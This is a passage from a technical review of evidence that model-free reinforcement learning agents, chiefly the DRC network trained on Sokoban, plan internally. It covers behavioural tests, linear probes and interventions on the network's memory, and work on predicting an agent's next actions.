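$$s_t = \underbrace{f_\theta(f_\theta(\dots f_\theta}_{N \text{ times}}(s_{t-1}, i_t) \dots, i_t), i_t)$$

Each layer has its own weights and reuses them at every tick, so more ticks add computation without adding parameters. Chung and colleagues trained DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs three ticks per move. After the last tick, a small fully connected network converts the top layer's output and the encoded board into action probabilities and a value estimate.

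The innermost term of the formula is $s_{t-1}$, the state at the end of the previous move. DRC(3,3) therefore carries 19,200 numbers from one move to the next, and it can continue a computation that it could not finish in three ticks. By the time it chooses its fifth move, it has run 15 ticks.

The memory has the same layout as the board, so the network can store information about a square at that square. The convolutions cover three by three cells, so information spreads by one square per layer, or at most nine squares per move in DRC(3,3). A shortcut called pool-and-inject spreads it faster. For each channel (one of the 32 numbers per cell), it takes the maximum and the average over the whole board, combines them using learned weights, and feeds the result to every cell at the next tick. For example, if one channel marked the boxes that still needed a target, its average would give every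 cell access to the number of boxes left.

### Judging planning by its effects

Guez and colleagues acknowledge that many definitions of planning require an explicit look-ahead with a model, but they object to this requirement with a thought experiment. Suppose someone trains a deep network on a planner's examples until it imitates the planner almost perfectly. The network would not count as planning under a definition based on mechanism, even though it shows the same foresight. Guez and colleagues therefore judge planning by its effects, an approach they call behaviourist.

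The effects are the three signs mentioned earlier: generalisation, learning from fairly little data and good use of extra thinking time. A chess planner, for example, should need less data because the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every position.

However, an agent could show these effects without planning. A good pattern recogniser also generalises to new boards, and usually does so better with more training. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, object that the DRC paper does not precisely define what it means by claiming that the network plans. Still, the behaviourist approach has the practical advantage that researchers can compare very different networks on the same tests.

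### The Sokoban comparison and the training budget

Guez and colleagues trained each network on Sokoban levels with four boxes, then measured the share of unseen levels it solved. DRC and the general-purpose networks in the table have no built-in planning procedure, while the other three designs do.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
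| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, with 15-step rollouts | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM, three layers and three ticks | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| Value Iteration Network | 12% | 56% |

DRC learned much faster than the others and failed to solve 1% of the levels, a quarter as many as the ResNet. In Boxworld, a puzzle where the agent must open coloured boxes in the right order to get keys, DRC solved about 80% of levels after 200 million steps, while the best ResNet solved about 50%.

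Chung and colleagues say that non-planning agents typically perform poorly in planning domains, but the table shows that this depends on how long the agents are trained. If solving fewer than half the levels counts as poor performance, the ResNet and the plain convolutional network both perform poorly after 20 million steps, but neither does after a billion. Chung and colleagues train for 25 million steps, which is close to the shorter of the two.

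The criterion also fails for explicit planners, since I2A solved fewer levels than the plain convolutional network at both points.

Guez and colleagues produced a strong reactive agent while looking for harder levels. They trained DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, and reset its memory at every step, so it could carry nothing from one move to the next. It still solved about 95% of the ordinary levels. They then generated new levels, and those that the agent failed ten times in a row became the "medium" set.

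Harder levels separate the networks for longer. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the training of DRC(3,3) and a ResNet on ordinary levels and tested both on unseen ordinary and medium levels:

| Training steps | Ordinary: DRC | Ordinary: ResNet | Medium: DRC | Medium: ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
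| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

DRC's lead shrinks from 7.6 percentage points to 1.4 on ordinary levels and from 29 to 17 on medium levels, where DRC remains clearly better. But the ResNet at two billion steps solves more medium levels than DRC did at 100 million. The medium set may also favour DRC somewhat, because an agent without memory failed to solve these levels, and a ResNet may well fail for similar reasons.

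A test that uses performance to detect planning would therefore have to specify both the difficulty of the levels and the amount of training. Even then, a rising score would be ambiguous, because the ResNet may have learned to recognise more patterns or to plan within a single pass. Taufeeque and colleagues did find signs of a plan in its activations.

Network size is a poor explanation for the difference in learning speed between the ResNet and DRC. Guez and colleagues list 52.6 million parameters for the ResNet and 2.0 million for DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 3.07 million and 1.29 million in their versions, and the original team told them that some of the published figures were typographical errors.

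### Fewer levels and more boxes

To test how well DRC learns from limited data, Guez and colleagues trained it on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels, repeating the smaller sets many times. They measured the generalisation gap (the share of training levels solved minus the share of unseen levels solved) for DRC(3,3) and for DRC(1,1), this time with its memory intact. After training on 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1).

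The larger network memorised less and generalised better than the smaller one, contrary to what one might expect. The same pattern appeared in Boxworld, and again when both networks learned Sokoban by imitating an expert, so it doesn't depend entirely on how the agents explored. With only 1,000 levels, the networks also did worse on the training levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a varied set contains enough easy levels for an agent to work its way up to harder ones, and that an agent may get stuck on a small set.

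The networks, which had trained only on levels with four boxes, were then tested on levels with up to seven on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5%, and it still solved more than 90% of levels. DRC(1,1)'s performance fell by 18.5%, and an earlier study had reported a 34% drop for I2A in the same setup. More boxes create arrangements that never occurred in training, so DRC(3,3) must have learned something more general than how to handle familiar four-box boards.

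These results are good evidence that DRC(3,3) generalises, but most of the comparisons are between a larger DRC and a smaller one. They show that more layers and ticks help, which is weaker than showing that an implicit planner generalises better than a non-planner.

### Extra time before the first move

The third test comes closest to separating planning from pattern recognition. Guez and colleagues replaced up to ten of a trained DRC network's opening moves with no-ops, actions that leave the board unchanged. The network kept computing during these steps but received no new information about the level. Across five networks tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, the extra steps raised performance by about 5%. A flat LSTM with one layer and one tick did not improve.

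An agent that had learned a fixed response to each board would not benefit from this time. But DRC may benefit only because it starts each level with an empty memory and needs the first few steps to fill it with a good description of the board. The flat LSTM also starts with an empty memory and gained nothing, which counts against this explanation, but it is a much weaker player and may have lacked the skill to use a better description. Deciding between this explanation and planning requires looking at what changes inside the network while it waits.

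Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7% in their own DRC. Most of the effect appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, though on hard levels it kept growing until about 200 million. Chung and colleagues trained their DRC for 25 million steps and cite the original paper for its planning-like behaviour. Their agent may already have benefited from thinking time, but the evidence for this comes from other agents, most of which were trained for much longer.

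The tests can disagree about the same agent. Taufeeque and colleagues report that DRC(1,1) plays better with extra thinking time, and that Guez and colleagues found this too. Yet it generalised poorly after training on 10,000 levels. It therefore counts as an implicit planner by the thinking-time test but looks doubtful by the generalisation test, and Guez and colleagues give no rule for combining the results.

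### Which parts of the network matter

DRC(3,3) applies nine layers in sequence for each move. Guez and colleagues tried two other ways to spend the same number of layer updates:

- DRC(9,1) stacks nine different layers and runs them once. It learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good on ordinary levels.
- DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times. It was less effective, though it also had far fewer weights to work with, the same number as DRC(1,1).

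Repeated ticks within a move are therefore useful but not essential. When Guez and colleagues trained on medium levels instead, DRC(9,1) overtook DRC(3,3), solving 94% after a billion steps compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). It also solved 80% of the "hard" set, which consists of levels that an earlier DRC(3,3) had failed to solve. An explicit tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of these, but took ten hours instead of 48 minutes. DRC(9,1) runs only one tick per move, but it carries its memory from one move to the next, so it can spread a computation over several moves.

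Flat LSTMs performed poorly. They compress the board into a list of 200 numbers before processing it, so their memory no longer matches the board square by square. The three-layer version solved only 74% of levels after a billion steps, despite having as many layers and ticks as DRC(3,3). Recurrence alone is evidently not enough to perform well, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grid, because the flat LSTM's layers hold only 1,200 numbers in total, a sixteenth of DRC's state.

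A simpler grid-shaped memory with one gate did nearly as well as the ConvLSTM, but a version without gates was unstable. Pool-and-inject sped up early learning but did not change the final result.

### What extra computation does for a model-free policy

DRC combines a grid-shaped memory, many layers, repeated ticks and a state that lasts between moves, so it is hard to tell how much the additional computation contributes. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) studied this question with a simpler network in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, beginning with two theorems.

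A policy can be modelled as a computer program with a limited number of steps to choose each action. All programs have the same cap on their length, so a policy can't store an unlimited table of answers. Let $g(n)$ and $t(n)$ be two time limits for an input of length $n$. If $g(n)$ grows more slowly than $t(n)/\log t(n)$, there is a decision problem that some policy solves perfectly in roughly $t(n)$ steps, while every policy limited to $g(n)$ steps does arbitrarily worse. For example, a limit of $n^2$ steps can be too low for a problem that a policy could solve in roughly $n^3$ steps.

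The proof constructs a problem where each starting state contains the code of some program, followed by padding. The correct action is the opposite of the one that program would choose in the same state. A policy with enough time can simulate the program and choose the opposite action. A faster policy will sometimes encounter a state that contains its own code, where its choice is wrong by construction. The penalty for a wrong choice can be arbitrarily large.

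The second theorem concerns generalisation. In a similar problem, each correct action shortens the padding by one symbol, a wrong action ends the episode, and the agent earns its reward when none is left. If training includes only the finitely many short inputs, a fast policy can memorise the answers and perform perfectly on them. It still fails on infinitely many longer inputs, whereas the slower policy solves them all. Both theorems show that such problems exist, but the problems are artificial, and neither theorem establishes that Sokoban is one of them.

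For their experiments, Ghugare and colleagues designed the interpolation recurrent unit, or IRU. It takes an input $x$, starts from a memory $c_0$ of zeros and repeats this update:

$$c_{i+1} = f_i \odot c_i + (1 - f_i) \odot I_i$$

The network computes the gate $f_i$ and the new content $I_i$ from $x$ and the current memory. Each update is a weighted average of old and new content. The gate sets the balance, which can change from round to round while the network's learned parameters stay the same. Unlike DRC, the IRU does not need a top-down view of the board, and its memory starts at zeros for each move.

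The tests covered 31 tasks. Four come from Boxpick, where an agent carries boxes to targets on a small grid, and two from Lights Out, a puzzle where pressing one switch also flips its neighbours. The other 25 are simulated navigation and robot tasks that the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Going from one round to ten increased performance by up to ten times on the harder Boxpick and robot-arm tasks, but only slightly on navigation.

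The next table gives success rates on the training tasks for a ten-round IRU, a ResNet with about five times as many parameters as the IRU and about twice the computation, and a plain feedforward network about as large as the IRU.

| Task | IRU, 10% of training | ResNet, 10% of training | IRU, end | ResNet, end | Plain network, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick, four boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the grid | 88.0% | 45.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
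| Boxpick, three boxes to a neighbouring quarter | 88.6% | 77.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 60.5% |
| Boxpick, one of four boxes off target | 94.0% | 91.0% | 95.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% |
| Boxpick, two of four boxes off target | 95.5% | 69.2% | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Lights Out, 3 by 3 | 65.4% | 44.3% | 100.0% | 84.2% | 0.5% |
| Lights Out, 4 by 5 | 30.9% | 0.5% | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The first row shows the same pattern as Sokoban, with a wide gap early in training that almost disappears by the end. In the larger Lights Out puzzle, the ResNet never started to learn, so whether more training closes the gap depends on the task. A lack of computation can't explain the ResNet's failure, since it used more computation than the IRU. Applying the same step repeatedly seems to suit such puzzles better than applying a long series of different steps.

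Ghugare and colleagues also trained agents on short tasks and tested them on longer ones. In one version of Boxpick, agents trained with only one box out of place and were tested with all four out of place. The IRU did better than the plain network on every task of this kind and better than the ResNet on four of them.

Extra rounds of computation might help an agent explore better and so collect better data, or they might help it learn more from the same data. To separate these effects, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second, passive agent on the experience of an active one. A passive agent with five rounds did far better than one with a single round, even when the active agent had used only one round and played badly. A passive one-round agent learned little from a five-round agent's data. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the network could compute, not from the data it collected.

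They also measured when computation matters during an episode. Their "value of compute" is the return an agent loses by using fewer rounds for the next $n$ moves:

$$\text{VoC}_n(s_0) = v(s_0) - \left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^n v(s_n)\right)$$

Here $v$ is the value of the policy with more rounds, and the policy with fewer rounds chooses the $n$ moves that earn the rewards $r_k$ and lead to $s_n$. In the small Sokoban level, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and perfect play by the stronger policy, $v(s_0)$ is 0.59. If the weaker policy takes over for one move, the loss is the full 0.59 if it makes the fatal push and about 0.06 if it only bumps into the wall. In Boxpick, the loss from using one round instead of five peaked in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their places.

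Ghugare and colleagues did not test whether their agents plan, and the IRU would be hard to classify by its behaviour. It generalises to longer tasks, as an implicit planner should. But it retains no internal state between moves, so making it wait before its first move cannot improve its performance, and it would count as a non-planner under the thinking-time test.

The IRU also runs the same number of rounds on easy and hard positions. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary. Its policy applies one transformer block repeatedly and stops when another round would barely change its action probabilities. Tested on the Sokoban levels that Guez and colleagues had released, the policy solved about twice as many as a transformer that had separate weights for each layer and 16 times as many parameters. In the levels it solved, it ran more rounds when more pushes remained.

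## Evidence from inside the network that DRC plans

A network could pass all the behavioural tests without planning if it had learned enough rules of thumb. From millions of practice boards, it might learn to keep boxes out of corners, leave corridors open and move the most awkward box first, and these rules would carry over to new levels. Extra thinking time could also help without any planning, by letting the network fill its initially empty memory.

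Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues looked inside the network for better evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They tested the three conditions in their definition of planning:

1. The agent forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

Each condition needs its own evidence, because a network might encode its future moves without comparing them with alternatives, or encode a plan that has no effect on its actions.

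Bush and colleagues studied a DRC(3,3) after 250 million steps of training, ten times as many as Chung and colleagues gave their agents. It solved 97.3% of unseen levels. Its input was a symbol for each of the 64 squares inside the outer wall, rather than an image.

### A plan stored on the board

DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They gave every square two labels. One is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". Both labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode.

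In the small level used earlier, an agent about to play the six-move solution would produce these labels, with a dot for "never":

```
box pushes      agent's steps

.  →  .         ↑  →  .
.  ↑  .         ←  ↑  .
.  .  #         ↓  →  #
```

The left-hand map shows the box's whole route, up and then right. The right-hand map shows where the agent will walk, but not in what order. The agent starts on the middle square of the left column, next to one arrow leading down and another leading up, but only the step down begins the solution.

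To find out whether the network encodes these labels, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. At each square, a layer's memory holds 32 numbers, $g$. The probe has one vector of weights $w_k$ for each label $k$, and computes the score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. With five labels, it has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself. For comparison, other probes received the raw board instead of the network's memory.

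Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which gives all five labels equal weight. For each label, it combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of real cases the probe finds, and a perfect score is 1. The figures below are averages of the scores they report for the individual labels.

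| What the probe predicts | What it reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps | one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's steps | 3 by 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 3 by 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Reading the neighbouring squares helps the raw-board probes much more than the probes that read the network's memory, so most of the information about a square is in the memory for that square. The raw-board probes are a weak baseline, since a linear classifier wouldn't be expected to find a route from a few squares, but the comparison does show that the network, not the probe, computed the predictions. An agent that relied on rules of thumb would have little obvious use for predictions about pushes many moves away.

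DRC does not seem to store its plan as a list of moves such as "down, right, up", at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the agent's action from one to ten steps ahead. Each probe read a layer's memory for the whole board and had 10,240 weights, but it did only slightly better than a probe on the raw board. Such a list is also hard to read off the maps. In the small level, two arrows lead away from the agent, and an observer can't tell which it will follow first.

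### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues watched the plan develop by applying the probes after every internal tick. Routes, often several at once, grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, which usually explores less than a search from one end because each half covers only part of the distance. Bidirectional search suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. Unlike standard search programs, the network extends many routes in the same tick, because a convolution updates the whole board at once.

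Some routes also changed in ways that suggest the network evaluates its plans. In one level, the first decoded plan pushed a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the decoded route had switched to a longer one. In another level, the network first assigned two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that had an alternative target.

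These are individual examples from handmade levels, and they don't show why the agent's route changed. To measure plan improvement more broadly, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five "thinking steps" (15 extra ticks) at the start of 1,000 episodes. In all three layers, the decoded maps became steadily better predictions of what the agent would later do.

A further experiment makes it less likely that the improvement comes from the network still building its description of the board. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor, a box next to it, and another box and target at the far end. The tempting first move is to push the nearby box onto its target, but this seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps when the corridors were two squares long, but it needed two steps to do so when they were ten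 squares long and three when they were 14.

A longer corridor should not add much to the time needed to fill the memory with a description of the board. Information does take time to travel along a corridor, because DRC's convolutions pass it only from square to square, but the decoded plans show that a plan was travelling along the longest corridors. The planned path grew backwards from the far box, and when it reached the entrance, the network's plan for the nearby box changed from sealing the corridor to moving the box out of the way.

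The network also formed plans on boards unlike any in its training. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the decoded routes still connected boxes to targets, although in some levels they later disappeared for no known reason. When a new wall blocked a planned route partway through an episode, the network found another route. It adapted less reliably when removing a wall opened a shortcut, and kept its old, longer route in two of the five examples shown. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may stop searching for a better route once it has a complete one.

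### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. In their "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally takes the short one. The experiment tried to make it take the long one:

1. Take the probe's weight vectors for "never" and for the direction in which the agent would enter the long path.
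2. At every step, add the "never" vector to the memory at each square of the short path.
3. Add the direction vector to the memory at the first square of the long path, and stop once the agent has stepped there.
4. Count a success only if the agent then solves the level by the long path.

Adding a label's vector to the memory at a square raises the probe's score for that label. Suppose each square had two numbers instead of 32, the "never" vector was (2, 1), and the memory at a square was (0.5, −1). The score for "never" would be $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$. Adding the vector would change the memory to (2.5, 0) and raise the score to 5. The edit doesn't change the board or the network's weights, so the agent still sees that the short path is open.

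"Box-Shortcut" levels work the same way, with a short and a long route for a box. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, Bush and colleagues added random vectors of about the same size.

| Share of successful interventions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
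| Box-Shortcut, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short path can turn the agent away from it. Their results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of between 33 and 38 percentage points across the five sets in the Agent-Shortcut levels. The gap between trained and random vectors is still large everywhere except at the network's first layer in the Box-Shortcut levels, where the evidence is weaker.

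Bush and colleagues also tried to improve the agent's play, because an edit that makes it take a detour might only have confused it. They used 200 levels with the same kind of corridor trap as before. The agent solved none of them unaided but most of them with enough thinking steps. Adding a vector that marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would walk through, or one that marked the nearby box to be pushed aside, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. How often this worked depended on the layer and the strength of the edit. The improvement is hard to explain as disruption, because the agent still had to solve the rest of the level by itself.

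The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues tested the agent every million steps for the first 50 million and found that the better the probes could read its plans, the more additional levels it solved when given time to think. Many other abilities improve over the same period, so this correlation is weaker evidence about the plan's role than the interventions are. The result still suggests that Chung and colleagues' DRC was already forming plans after its 25 million steps, though probably less accurate ones than the fully trained network's.

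### Editing single steps on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar experiments on their own DRC(3,3), using the hardest of the standard levels. Their probe for box pushes was more than 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. They also edited the memory more precisely. If $h$ is the memory and $p$ the probe's vector for the desired direction, the new memory is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

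This makes the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$. In the two-number example, with $\alpha = 3$, the memory would change from (0.5, −1) to (1.7, −0.4), which gives a score of 3. If the score were already above 3, nothing would change. The scores for the other labels are also set to zero.

Editing the plan for a box changed the box's movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a success if any of them worked without causing such a dead end. By this measure, 82.5% of cases succeeded. Editing the plan for the agent's own steps worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous measure.

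The last result doesn't necessarily conflict with the success rates above 90% in the Agent-Shortcut levels, because the tasks were very different. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited a whole path in levels that offered a good alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the plan only at the current square of the agent or box, in levels where most alternatives are bad, so the rest of the stored plan still contradicted the edit. When they stopped intervening, the network usually went back to a better plan. Box movements are probably the core of the plan, with the agent's walking route worked out around them. Bush and colleagues reached the same view because the decoded box routes contained far fewer mistakes than the decoded walking routes.

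The network's resistance to dead ends could be a sign that it evaluates plans, but a simple learned rule against pushing boxes into corners would produce it too.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that, in levels where placing the first box badly can block the solution, the agent tends to push that box onto a target about four steps too early. Giving it six thinking steps prevents this. The agent also makes time to think by walking in circles, which they call pacing. Each circle returns it to the same position, but the network keeps computing along the way, and its decoded plan changes 60% faster during circles than at other times. When they gave the agent a small bonus for standing still during training, it stood still more and circled less, but the total time spent on both stayed the same. This suggests that the agent benefited from the delay that pacing created.

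### Does the network search?

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, because a network can improve a plan without comparing it with another. Searching means generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They are confident that DRC has a plan that controls its actions, but they doubt that it searches. They tried to train a probe to find the value of each plan, but failed. The benefit of thinking time also did not depend on how many positions A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve a level. They have low confidence that DRC does not search, and say that their other evidence is compatible with search.

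Bush and colleagues describe the process as evaluative search because the network replaces routes that don't work with routes that do. Their observations show that the plan improves, but not why one route replaces another. Of the three conditions, evaluation therefore has the weakest support from probes alone.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 follow-up to the work by Taufeeque and colleagues, looks for this missing mechanism in the network's weights. It identifies path channels in the network's memory, each of which represents movement in a particular direction. Activity in the "push right" channel at a given square means that the plan includes pushing a box right from there. Plan extension kernels are small sets of convolutional weights that spread this activity from one square to the next.

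Suppose a box has open floor to its right. The "push right" channel is active at the box's square, and a kernel passes part of this activity to the next square on the right, then to the one after that. Other kernels work backwards from a target, marking the square from which a box could reach it, then the square before that. The two partial paths can meet. In effect, the kernels have learned the Sokoban rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right.

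The strength of the activity works somewhat like a value. When two routes compete, only the one with stronger activity survives. If a route runs into an obstacle, its activity weakens, and the weakening can spread back along the path until an alternative takes over. The same activity therefore represents both the path and its value, which may be why a separate probe for plan values found nothing.

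If this account is right, DRC meets the second condition in a limited way. Unlike ordinary search, it plans for each box separately instead of representing complete future positions of the board, and each of its layers keeps its own version of the plan. The follow-up also explains only part of the network. But the kernels predict where a push leads, which is part of what a world model does, so DRC is an implicit planner only in the sense that it has no built-in world model.

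### A rediscovery test with AI agents

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent, the game and the question that Bush and colleagues asked. They withheld the original results and disabled web access. Before the experiment, they divided those results into 11 parts: four about probing, four about how plans form and three about interventions. Over three runs, their system recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11. It did best on the probing results and missed the finding that the network plans in both directions.

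The test only counted which findings the agents reported, so the missing result is not evidence against bidirectional search. Du and Chung say the agents missed this result because they had difficulty developing deeper explanations from their initial findings. The agents' successes are some evidence that other investigators with the same materials would reach similar conclusions. Du and Chung report no result that challenges the original study.

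It is still far from an independent replication. Chung co-authored both papers, the scoring rewarded agreement with the first, and the agents did not start from a newly designed experiment. The language models may also have learned about the 2025 paper during training, which disabling web access can't undo. However, simpler systems built on some of the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, so any knowledge they had of the paper was not enough to reproduce it.

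### Other DRC networks and other games

Bush and colleagues repeated their main tests on two other DRC networks after 100 million training steps. DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks per move, solved 84.9% of unseen levels. Its plans were readable and improved during thinking steps, but five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium levels. DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick per move, solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% from thinking. It stored clear plans only in its later layers and took more moves to complete them. Interventions worked in both networks, but the vectors for DRC(9,1) had to be four times as strong. Planning therefore does not require repeated ticks within a move.

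The evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, is weaker. The agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and certain pills let it eat the ghosts for 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on randomly generated mazes and present preliminary probing results as evidence that it plans there too, but probing alone can't show that a plan affects behaviour. Mini PacMan also resembles Sokoban in the respect that matters most for DRC, since both take place on a grid where events mostly affect neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment without this structure.

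In 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied recurrent, model-free agents that forage for food in a simulated landscape rather than solve puzzles. They found planning-like behaviour and used decoders, which serve the same purpose as probes, to read the agents' positions from their internal activity. The decoded positions are weaker evidence of planning, because an agent that has to find its way back to food needs to track its position whether or not it compares routes. Even its position a few steps ahead may be predictable from its current position and heading. A stronger test would be to look for a route that the agent considered and rejected, or to change a stored destination and see whether the agent goes to the new one.

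### A plan inside a network without memory

The preliminary evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory, is the hardest result to fit into the three categories. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks, each containing two convolutions, and 32 channels. They used the same algorithm as for their main DRC and trained for the same 250 million steps.

Probes could read plans for both the boxes and the agent from its activations. The box plans became clearer up to about the tenth block and the agent plans up to about the sixteenth, so the network may work out where the boxes should go before it works out the agent's route. Bush and colleagues show four levels in detail. By the tenth block, the decoded box plan was successful in two of them and still flawed in the other two. Some routes changed from block to block much as DRC's change from tick to tick.

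Interventions succeeded most often in the first block, even though the plans were easier to read in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan there and refines it afterwards. But activations so close to the input may mostly describe the board, in which case marking a square as "never" would have much the same effect as drawing a wall on it. The agent would then take the detour because it misperceived the level, not because its plan had changed. The evidence for planning is therefore less convincing for the ResNet than for DRC, although Taufeeque and colleagues also report a plan in their own ResNet that influences its actions.

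If the finding holds, the thinking-time test misses planning in networks without memory, since they can't benefit from waiting.

Chung and colleagues' IMPALA agent could still be a non-planner. It had 15 convolutional layers, compared with 48 in this ResNet, and a tenth of the training. The ResNet's box plans were clearest at its tenth block, after 20 convolutional layers, which is more than the IMPALA agent has in total. A shallower network might still plan over shorter distances, but testing this would require the same probes and interventions that revealed DRC's plans.

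## Predicting an agent's next actions, category by category

Chung and colleagues drew up the three categories to study how well an observer can predict what a trained agent will do next. In the slides for their paper, they give the example of a self-driving car. A safety system could step in if it predicted that the car was about to run a red light, and passengers and other drivers would like to know which way the car will turn. The agent has finished training, so the observer forecasts its behaviour without trying to improve it.

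### Two forecasts over five steps

The observer knows the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the agent has just chosen, and has to estimate

$$P\big(f(H_{t:T}) \mid s_t, a_t\big)$$

Here $H_{t:T}$ is everything that happens from now until the end of the episode, and $f$ picks out the part that the observer wants to know. In action prediction, $f$ gives the next five actions, $a_{t+1}$ to $a_{t+5}$. In event prediction, it is

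$$\max_{k=1,\dots,5}\ g(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

where $g$ is 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 if it doesn't, so the maximum is 1 if the event happens at least once. For their event, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty tile of each Sokoban level blue and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The blue tile works like any other piece of floor and earns no reward.

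Suppose the agent has just chosen the step down in the small level used earlier. The five actions to predict are the rest of the solution: right, up, left, up, right. If the blue tile is in the top left corner, the event happens, because the agent reaches it on its fifth step. If the tile is one square further right, the agent arrives a step too late and the correct answer is no.

An action forecast counts as correct only if all five predicted actions are right. Random guessing among Sokoban's five possible actions would succeed once in 3,125 attempts, and a predictor that gets each action right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 59% of sequences right.

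For the blue tile, the score is F1, as it was for the probes of DRC's memory. If the predictor forecasts 100 visits, 80 of them happen, and the agent makes 120 visits in total, F1 is 0.73. The score alone doesn't show whether most errors are missed events or false alarms. Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm could lead an operator to shut down an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

### What the predictor receives

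Chung and colleagues trained three agents with each of the four algorithms, for 25 million transitions per agent. They then recorded the agents' play and trained predictors on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 recorded transitions. They used another 10,000 transitions to decide when to stop training the predictors, and a further 10,000, from separate levels, to test them. They trained three predictors independently for each agent, or nine per algorithm.

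The baseline predictor receives only a picture of the board and the agent's current action. In the inner-state approach, the predictor also receives some of the intermediate computations that produced the action. Chung and colleagues took these from the middle layers, because early layers may only process the picture and the last ones may contain little beyond the current action and its value.

For MuZero, the predictor receives the most visited rollout in the search tree, as a series of imagined boards and moves. For Thinker, it receives all the rollouts from the planning phase and the tree representation the agent used. For DRC, it receives the hidden states from before the first internal tick and after each of the three ticks. For IMPALA, it receives the output of the last convolutional block.

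A convolutional network converts each picture or set of activations into a list of 128 numbers and, for the boards, adds the action taken there. A three-layer transformer then combines these lists to make the forecast. DRC's hidden states become four lists and IMPALA's layer becomes one, in addition to the list for the current board. A rollout becomes one list per imagined step. A rollout also already resembles the forecast, since it consists of moves in the order the agent might play them, whereas the predictor has to learn from examples what DRC's and IMPALA's activations mean.

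### How much the inner states help

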